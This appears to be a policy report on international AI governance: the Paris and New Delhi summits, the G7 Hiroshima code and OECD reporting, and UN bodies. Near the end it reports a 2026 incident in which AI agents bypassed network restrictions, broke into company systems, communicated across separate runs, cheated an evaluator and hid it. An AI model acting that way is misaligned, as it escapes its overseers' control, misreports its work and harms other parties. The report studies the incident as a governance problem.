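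On the second day, US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He criticized the EU's rules on online content and the costs its data protection law imposes on small firms, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His most quoted line, which heads The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, was that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He did, however, ask for international regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it.

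Vance's speech doesn't fully explain why the United States refused to sign. He mainly attacked European regulation, but the Paris statement regulates nothing and contains little about safety. Neither Washington nor London immediately explained its decision, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The Wire's *Paris AI Summit India Urges Global Standards* relayed a better clue from the Financial Times, which cited an unnamed official as saying that the wording on international governance had put the Americans off. The statement calls for coordination in international governance, and its endorsers reaffirm their commitment to a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel.

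Britain's reasons are less clear. The prime minister's office said that the country had not been able to agree on every part of the declaration and would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest, according to British press reports cited by The Wire. The remarks do not identify the disputed parts, so they do not show whether Britain objected to the substance or wanted to stay close to Washington.

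The Paris summit doesn't fit a simple trade-off between breadth and depth, in which weaker commitments attract more countries. Signatories at Paris committed to less on frontier safety than they had at Seoul, yet two countries that had endorsed everything at Seoul refused to sign. In the economic models, a state stays out because joining is burdensome. Joining at Paris would have required almost nothing of the United States, which seems to have stayed out because it disliked the policy direction the wording implied.

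### How New Delhi drew its endorsers

India's declaration left out nearly everything that a government might refuse. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement and never in Bletchley's. "Governance", the subject that had reportedly put off the Americans, does not appear, and neither does "safety" or "risk". The nearest equivalent is a sentence about understanding "potential security aspects". The endorsers "take note" of an initiative six times, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge something without necessarily supporting it.

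India also seems to have fixed the wording before it knew who would sign. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, has the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsers' names, but its wording matches the final text apart from small corrections. On 20 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories, according to TIME's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished the following afternoon. It appeared that night with 88 endorsers. The organisers probably spent the delay collecting names, since the wording had hardly changed in eleven days.

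The counts vary mainly because some include organisations as well as countries. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) explained that Vaishnaw's 88 were 86 countries and two organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gave a total of 91 on 24 February, which makes 89 countries. The list of 87 in the table includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

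Of those 87 countries, 36 had not been on the first Paris list. They include the United States and Britain, but also Russia, Iran and Cuba. Seven countries that were on the Paris list, including Nigeria and South Africa, are not among the 87, even though the later text makes no demands.

The United States signed the declaration but still opposed global rules for AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, told the summit, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The United States signed a separate AI declaration with India on the same day. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers that Washington may support cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding. The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, and China was "all but absent," as TIME put it. China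 still endorsed the declaration, which suggests that endorsing it committed countries to little.

### Why the wording changed

There is little evidence that new members diluted the New Delhi text, although theory suggests they would. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text, including the United States, China, Britain and India. These governments had already accepted a sentence about catastrophic harm at Bletchley. Newcomers might have resisted such a sentence, but there is no sign that they needed to, because the draft already omitted it. India may have written the draft with reluctant states in mind, in which case prospective members still influenced the text.

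The new US administration, which took office in January 2025, is more often blamed for the softer wording. The timing counts against this explanation for Paris. In their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs of a preparatory group on governance, said that 29 states had worked in the group for seven months before the summit. EU governments had approved the summit statement by 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), so Vance's speech on 11 February cannot have changed the wording. The hosts could still have softened the text in January to please Washington, but the United States refused to sign it anyway. American influence is more plausible at New Delhi, where the statement left out the wording that had reportedly caused the refusal.

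The host countries broadened the summits' agenda beyond safety. South Korea placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The texts from that summit already refer to the next meeting as the "AI Action Summit", so France had dropped "safety" from the title eight months before the change of government in Washington. India then organised its summit around seven pillars, including skills and energy efficiency, and only one concerns whether AI systems are trustworthy. Arnav Joshi, a technology lawyer, described the sequence to DW as a shift "from safety to action and now to impact".

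The hosts' priorities best explain the change of direction at Paris, and American objections probably help explain what was missing at New Delhi. The lighter wording seems more a cause of the growth in membership than a result of it. But four summits are too few to separate these influences clearly, and a host that wants a large summit has reason to choose priorities that many countries share.

### Whether development crowded out safety

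A country with no frontier developer has little reason to attend a summit about how other countries' companies should test their models. It has more immediate concerns, such as whether it will have the computing power, trained people and electricity to use AI at all. In a speech, the United Nations Secretary-General said that AI's power sits in the hands of a few while most developing nations are "left out in the cold", and he warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". If richer states want these countries to accept common safety standards one day, they have to discuss what these countries need. Lost jobs and energy shortages are also harms, even if not catastrophic.

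Critics reply that governments created the summits to coordinate action on the threats from advanced AI, and that no other meeting of leaders was doing so. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported complaints that the New Delhi declaration was too generic to protect the public. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found that it set out principles but no accountability mechanisms. By contrast, IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, from an association of privacy professionals, found much more emphasis on global cooperation and shared tools than expected, almost a return to the discussions at Bletchley. That emphasis is hard to find in the declaration, though it may have been present in the conversations in New Delhi.

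The critics are right that safety disappeared when later hosts left out the frontier risks, but covering development did not require this. The Bletchley Declaration contains passages on the digital divide and on helping developing countries build capacity, a few paragraphs from its warning about catastrophic harm. The Seoul ministers' statement has a whole part on inclusivity alongside its thresholds.

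Development topics could even have strengthened a safety agreement, because in Barrett's model a benefit reserved for members can persuade states to accept a burdensome duty. The New Delhi summit offered no such benefit. Its declaration describes the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary library of tools and benchmarks, as something that "all can access", so states gain no extra access by endorsing the declaration, and endorsing it imposes no duty on them.

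### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The word "safe" has returned, but the agenda is broad and does not mention frontier models or thresholds. The federal department for the environment, transport, energy and communications is leading the preparations, and Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is coordinating them. The preparations include public consultations and smaller events. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit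 2027* (2026).

The Swiss hosts want a more lasting result than another declaration. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, has spoken of setting up stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). He also wants to stress developing countries' participation and governance that works in practice, La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. The summit will run back-to-back with the UN telecommunications agency's annual AI for Good meeting. Outside the government, people consulted for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) were openly frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation.

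Switzerland has not announced any plan to take up the Seoul ministers' unfinished work on thresholds, though that would be an obvious place to start. The United Arab Emirates, which endorsed the main text at all four earlier summits, will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo.

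## The G7 and the countries that support its Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 has kept the Hiroshima AI Process texts it wrote in 2023 and, mostly through Japan, invited other countries to support them. Each AI summit, by contrast, has produced a new text, and each host has had to find endorsers from scratch.

The G7 reached agreement quickly, probably because only seven governments and the EU took part. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to begin talks on generative AI. By 30 October they had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group. In Paris on 2 May 2024, Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, launched the Friends Group of countries that support the process. It began with 49 countries and regions,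 including the G7 members, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported when Australia joined.

Countries join by supporting the "spirit" of the process. They do not negotiate the wording first, so reluctant newcomers cannot weaken the code. They also have little influence over what it contains, but a government has to do almost nothing to support it.

### The principles and the code

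The guiding principles for developers have 11 points, and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* expands them into 11 actions. In brief, developers should:

1. identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both internal and independent testing, especially before release;
2. watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
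3. publish a report on every significant new release, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and publish policies for managing risk, and train staff to follow them;
6. protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other assets from theft, including by insiders;
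7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where this is technically feasible;
8. give priority to research on reducing risks;
9. give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. contribute to international technical standards;
11. manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

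The code's first action contains most of what matters for frontier safety. It lists risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. This list is about as specific as the Seoul ministers were six months later. The code also has something like a red line, under which organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". But the code, which uses the word "appropriate" about thirty times, sets no threshold for "substantial", so each company decides for itself which risks qualify.

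Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, point out that the code aligns closely with policies that G7 members already had. This may explain why the members agreed on it so quickly, and it suggests that the code required little change from the governments that wrote it. Those governments made one promise of their own, which was to propose ways of monitoring whether organisations follow the code.

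### What companies report and what the OECD checks

The G7 kept that promise under Italy's presidency in 2024, when its officials asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer. They found some questions repetitive and some terms unclear, and worried about confidential information, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase* recorded. The OECD launched the finished Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025.

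The original questionnaire had seven sections, which organisations answered in their own words. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the subjects as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to be in an eligible jurisdiction, answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. Before publishing each report in full, the OECD checks that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work. It may ask for supporting information that it does not publish, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". If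 a company wrote that outside experts had tested its model for biological risks, the OECD would check that the link to their findings worked, but not whether the tests were any good.

Organisations that commit to the code and complete a report can appear on an OECD webpage under the "HAIP Brand", which is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD can remove an organisation that misses its annual update, ignores a request for more information, or has acted inconsistently with its report. The last ground is potentially the most useful, but the penalty is only removal from the webpage, and since the OECD does not verify the answers, an employee, journalist or researcher would probably have to expose the inconsistency.

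Unverified reports still have some value because they put claims on the record that outsiders can compare and later test. Some participants also found the exercise useful internally, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. The OECD's 2025 analysis of the reports found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, as reported in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. But that finding relies on the companies' own descriptions, and companies with poor practices did not have to describe them.

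The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026. Model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems made by others) now answer different sets of questions. More of the questions are closed, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*. The aim is to attract smaller organisations. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and the clothing retailer Zalando (OECD, 2026). Closed questions should make reports easier to write and compare, but they leave less room for the details that matter most for a frontier model. Reports from retailers also increase the total without providing any information about frontier development.

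### Membership has grown faster than reporting

Six countries joined the Friends Group one or two at a time in 2024, from Kenya in May to Viet Nam in December, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025, as the ministry reported in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025). The group had 66 members by its March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

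A separate Partners' Community, for companies and other organisations that support the Friends Group, grew from 16 members to 38 between February 2025 and March 2026. The number of organisations that had published reports grew much more slowly, from 19 in the first round (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*) to 24 by late 2025 (Observatorio Global UDLAP) and 25 on 4 May 2026. The latest figures are from a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

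| Date | Friends Group | Partners' Community | Organisations with published reports | Source of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | Not yet launched | Framework not yet launched | Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| Feb to Apr 2025 | 55 (Feb) | 16 (Feb) | 19 (Apr) | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications; CAIDP; OECD |
| Late 2025 | 58 (Oct) | 26 (Oct) | 24 | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications; Observatorio Global UDLAP |
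| Mar to May 2026 | 66 (Mar) | 38 (Mar) | 25 (May) | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications; CAIDP |
| Aug to Oct 2026 | 70 (Aug) | 52 (Oct) | 31 under version 2.0 (Oct) | 春夏冬 |

Governments join the Friends Group, but organisations write the reports. The 25 reporting organisations can have their headquarters in at most 25 countries, so at least 40 of the 65 countries in the group in March 2026 were home to none of them. This matters less for frontier safety because most of those countries have no frontier developer, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in the first round. The more important gap is among developers, since the list of partners in October 2025 did not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

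### What the Friends Group asks of governments

Only 34 of the 66 members attended the Tokyo meeting, and nine of those, including Japan, sent ministers. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced at the meeting an Action Plan for the coming year, which members carry out "on a voluntary basis". The plan consists mainly of workshops on the OECD's principles and the Reporting Framework, seminars, studies of how different governance frameworks fit together, and training courses run with the World Bank.

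Four governments, those of Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt, lead projects in the plan. Companies and other partners lead most of the rest, and several of their entries describe work they were already doing. Anthropic's entry, for example, covers its existing safety publications. The project most closely related to the risks of frontier AI is a workshop on modelling large-scale risks to society, planned by SaferAI, a European nonprofit. The plan doesn't require any government to test a model, pass a law or make its developers file reports.

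It is hard to find a member that changed its rules because it joined. The Australian department said the framework was consistent with Australia's existing policy and with principles the country already supported. The United Arab Emirates treated membership as an honour. Its AI minister said the country had been "selected" and was the only Arab member at the time, according to Arab News Japan. The date of joining can also be unclear. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications says the country joined in May 2024, while Japan announced it that September.

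Singapore and Thailand offer better evidence that membership leads to some work. Singapore is helping Japan compare the Hiroshima code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which could make it easier for a company to follow both. Thailand is co-hosting a workshop to collect Southeast Asian views on an OECD policy toolkit, but it had already held one in August 2025, so the Action Plan may just have relabelled work already in progress.

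Japan has worked hard to recruit more countries. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists AI partnerships with ASEAN and Central Asia, and it brought officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries to Japan in the week of the Tokyo meeting. Brazil attended that meeting only as an observer and, like China, Russia, South Africa and Pakistan, was not on the October 2025 membership list. The list included India, Indonesia, Nigeria and the United States, but 27 of its 57 countries were EU members and only three were African.

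### What the leaders adopted at Evian

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. Before the summit, *G7 France*, a guide from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, predicted that they would focus on AI safety and strong international governance. The leaders adopted nine statements, which Macron (2026) listed in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. The statements cover subjects such as cancer, Ebola, critical minerals and drug trafficking, but none is about frontier AI.

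The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) includes a paragraph on frontier models. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to further discuss the opportunities and risks of AI. They also ask the G7's financial cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk more with other G7 groups. The paragraph does not cover testing models before release or losing control of them.

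The G7 did not commit itself at Evian to common standards for testing frontier models, although one paper gives that impression. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders unanimously agreed to "common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models, and places this beside the paragraph on frontier models. The phrase comes from a separate Evian text, the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), where the purpose of the standards is to "objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". In that call, the leaders promise to support research and evaluations in this area, but they say only that research benefits from common standards.

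Macron also used the phrase "common standards" about frontier models at his closing press conference. He said the leaders had agreed to build a platform where democracies could set such standards and share information about security, and that ministers would finalise the work in September. This is his account of a conversation, and no adopted statement contains the plan.

That conversation was the leaders' session with about a dozen technology executives on the summit's last day. According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), G7 leaders had met business representatives in a formal summit session only once before, with internet executives in 2011. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, along with executives from every G7 country and India. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the United States had ordered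 Anthropic to suspend two frontier models days earlier, and that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models.

The autumn meetings went somewhat further than the Evian summit. On 15 October, G7 finance ministers agreed to rehearse their response to AI-driven cyberattacks and use the results to revise their manuals, according to Reuters' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*. This is the most concrete step so far on the subject the leaders gave them, though the ministers' deputies had already been discussing such exercises.

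Five days later, the digital ministers met online and France issued a chair's statement on frontier AI. A chair's statement is the presidency's account of a meeting, so it commits the other members less than a joint declaration would. The ministers' declaration of May 2026 had covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological misuse. The October statement added unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, as 春夏冬 reported, and covered measures developers could take before release. The ministers also agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*.

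None of this created a new body. The statement includes the option of a high-level group to link the G7's digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy channels, but otherwise favours using existing institutions. Canada had wanted more, and on 22 September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts. He said the board would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

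### What the compliance scores measure

The G7 Research Group tracks whether members keep their summit promises. Kirton, the group's director, reported 74% compliance with the commitments on AI and quantum technology from the 2018 and 2025 summits, with the United States at 76%. For the digital commitments of the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the average was 91% and the United States scored 84%.

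The group usually gives each member +1 for fully complying with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. It averages these scores and converts them to a scale on which −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%, so an average of 0.48 becomes 74%. A member that partially complied with every commitment would get 50%, and one that fully complied with half and partially complied with the rest would get 75%. A score of 74% therefore does not mean that members fully kept about three-quarters of their commitments.

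The scores also don't reflect how hard the promises were to keep, a weakness that Downs and colleagues saw in compliance records for treaties. If leaders ask their finance ministers to "further discuss" AI, one meeting could be enough for a full score. In their AI statement at Kananaskis, the leaders launched a roadmap for getting businesses to adopt AI, which most governments wanted to do anyway.

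The scores still have some value. Governments often neglect even easy promises, and a low score would suggest that the G7 would struggle with harder ones. A better test would compare members with similar countries outside the G7. If South Korea and Australia took the same steps at the same rate without having promised to, the G7 commitments probably made little difference. Even then, the scores would measure only how well governments kept their own promises, not whether companies follow the Hiroshima code.

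### The objection about legitimacy

Seven rich democracies wrote the Hiroshima texts, and much of the world had no part in drafting them. Bitter notes that the G7's cooperation with AI companies excludes China, and thinks the one question the Evian summit left unanswered is whether this cooperation can claim universal legitimacy. The Friends Group lets more countries support the code, but they join after it has been drafted, so the group only partly resolves this question.

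The G7 has also been more willing to include other countries on some subjects than on others. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea all backed the Evian call on protecting minors. At the October meeting of digital ministers, the same five joined the discussion of young people's safety, while only the G7 members and the OECD discussed frontier AI.

Countries that feel left out have alternatives. More than 50 countries and international organisations attended a May 2026 meeting of China's own UN friends group on building AI capacity (人民網, *「AIキャパシティ・ビルディング国際協力フレンズグループ」特別会合が国連本部で開催*, 2026). In July, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia helped China, Russia and Brazil found an AI organisation in Shanghai (Starr, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, 2026). All four also belong to the Hiroshima Friends Group, so they evidently don't regard supporting the G7's code as choosing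 a side.

Defenders of the G7 can reply that some countries have to act first. The October chair's statement emphasises the G7's "unique role" in coordination among like-minded countries, and the speed of the 2023 negotiations supports that claim. The G7 also includes the United States, so an agreement among its members could cover a large share of frontier development even without China. The seven countries can begin some useful work on their own, such as rehearsing for attacks on banks. A limit on dangerous development would be less effective if only they adopted it, because a careless developer elsewhere could undo much of the benefit.

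The reply would be more convincing if the G7 had used its head start to take on stricter obligations. Three years after writing the code, G7 members still rely on voluntary company reports that the OECD does not verify. The obstacle seems to be what the G7 governments themselves will accept. Reluctant newcomers can't be blamed, since they did not write the rules.

The G7 can also meet with China. On 11 June 2026, its members and partner countries held a video conference with China about global economic imbalances, which Macron described as the first such meeting in over 20 years. Canada's proposal for a new board could also lead to a wider membership. Its model is the Financial Stability Board, which includes China, India and Brazil. Solomon had discussed AI safety with other G20 countries a few days before he raised the new board with the G7.

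## The United Nations as a forum for every country

The United Nations already includes every country that had no part in writing the G7's code, so nobody has to recruit members. The difficulty is what its 193 member states can agree on, and whether the few that host frontier developers will act on it.

Supporters of the UN route argue mostly from fairness. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. At the UN, these countries have the same standing as every other member. The UN has practical advantages too. The United States and China are both in the General Assembly, so no host has to decide whether to invite Beijing, and a text that both governments support would have very high coverage. The UN also has a permanent staff,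 so its work on AI doesn't restart each year with a new host's priorities.

The main drawback is that each country has one vote, however much AI it builds. The two countries that lead in AI have two of the 193 votes, about 1%. The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, has 134 members, or 69%, enough to win even a vote that needs a two-thirds majority. Developing countries can therefore largely set the agenda, and most of them have put access to AI ahead of limits on it. They can outvote the United States but can't bind it, because the General Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations.

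Consensus in the General Assembly is a custom, and it means only that no state asked for a vote. Any state can ask for one, and the majority then decides. A text adopted by consensus has no declared opponents, but some of the 193 members may not support it.

### An American resolution and a Chinese one

The United States drafted the resolution on safe AI that the General Assembly adopted in March 2024, and China co-sponsored it. In July, China led the resolution on capacity-building, which the United States co-sponsored. Both passed by consensus.

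Neither resolution can require a state to do anything, which made agreement easier. The American resolution leaves out military AI. In it, the Assembly asked governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law, but each government decides for itself which systems fail that test, and none has to tell the others what it decided. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaign groups cited this request in support of prohibitions. Their own list of candidates for prohibition included social scoring, biometric mass surveillance and systems that add meaningfully to the threat from chemical or biological weapons.

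The Chinese resolution is mainly about helping developing countries with skills, infrastructure and access. It also has a line supporting a non-discriminatory business environment, which names no country but was probably aimed at American limits on chip exports. The United States could accept that line because it had no consequences.

The resolutions gave diplomats terms to use in later talks. When governments met in Geneva two years later, one of the four themes was named "Safe, secure and trustworthy", a phrase from the title of the American resolution. This is a modest result, but negotiations are easier when they start from wording that both the United States and China have already accepted.

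### The 118 countries in none of the initiatives

In September 2024, an expert advisory body that Guterres had appointed the year before published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The body counted the countries in each of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Only the G7 members were in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, were in none.

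One of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement that no other country could have joined, which makes the G7's perfect record less striking. The figure of 118 is more informative but out of date. It implies that 75 countries were in at least one initiative, and 87 countries are on the New Delhi list, so at least 12 of the 118 have since joined one. But like the members of the Friends Group, these countries probably had little say over the wording, so their joining doesn't fully answer the complaint behind the figure.

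The experts recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a global data framework and a small AI office. They did not propose an international agency with powers of its own. According to the UN's text of his remarks, Guterres backed all the recommendations and urged governments to begin acting on them that same week at the Summit of the Future in New York.

### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

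World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at that summit on 22 September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Compact covers digital policy in general, and in its section on AI, governments commit to setting up the panel and the dialogue.

Its adoption shows that the Assembly can pass a text by consensus even when a member objects. Russia proposed a late amendment against UN interference in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African countries, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. After a morning's delay, the Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

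Guterres later called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance" in a speech that the United Nations published. "Universal" is fair, but "agreement" slightly overstates the Compact's status, because it is part of a General Assembly resolution and is not binding.

Spain and Costa Rica then led eleven months of negotiations over how the two new bodies would work. The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United States did not ask for a vote, though at the same meeting it requested one on a routine text about the UN's cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. According to the UN's record, it was the only country to vote against that text. The European Union's speaker welcomed the consensus on AI as "a strong signal to the world". The Group of 77 and China said their "considerable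 flexibility" should not be mistaken for giving up their priorities, above all capacity-building.

Resolution 79/325 assigns work to the UN but requires almost nothing of states. The Scientific Panel has to publish an annual report that synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and present it to the Global Dialogue, where governments and others compare experience and discuss cooperation. No government has to attend, answer the panel's questions, hand over data or follow its advice. The panel can't cover military AI, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which limits how much advice it can give.

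### How the panel got its 40 members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to the UN (2026). Guterres recommended 40 of them, from all regions, to serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote.

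Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who in its view was too close to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank.

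The governments that voted yes wanted different things from the panel. Britain asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. The European Union, speaking also for some of its partners, stressed scientific independence. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" and the panel's working methods to reflect countries at different stages of development. These requests are compatible in principle, but the panel's 40 members write its reports part-time and will have to choose among them.

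The opposing vote had no formal effect on the panel, because a simple majority was enough. It may matter more in practice, because the panel depends on what companies and governments choose to share, and most of the leading frontier developers are in the country that voted against it.

### What the panel found about loss of control

In a broad preliminary report published shortly before the Geneva meeting, the panel warned that AI was developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy, and that nobody could guarantee it would not cause catastrophic harm (Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, 2026). The panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, concerned a single incident.

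Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

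The panel defines loss of control as when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long named three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

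The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two readings of the incident. The ordinary reading is that the people involved neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The more worrying reading is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. Better network security would deal with much of the first problem, but it might not help for long with the second, because a capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them.

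The panel found that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Its mandate bars it from making recommendations, so it described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

It finds that a failure in one company's system can spread across borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. This supports sharing reports widely, but it is a weaker argument for sharing them among all 193 states, since most of these incidents will begin in the few countries where developers train and test such agents.

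The panel had no power to demand records. It relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and published research. If either company had left out something important, the panel would have had little chance of finding it.

The brief came out quickly, though, about two months after the events, probably partly because the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Governments go through the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line before publication, which takes years of preparation but makes it awkward for them to reject the result afterwards. No government has agreed to anything in the AI panel's brief, so any of them can ignore it.

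WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported that Guterres welcomed both the brief and the Norwegian and Finnish call for a new institution, and that he encouraged experts from frontier companies and AI safety institutes to work with the panel.

### The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew more countries than any previous AI summit. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chaired it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants.

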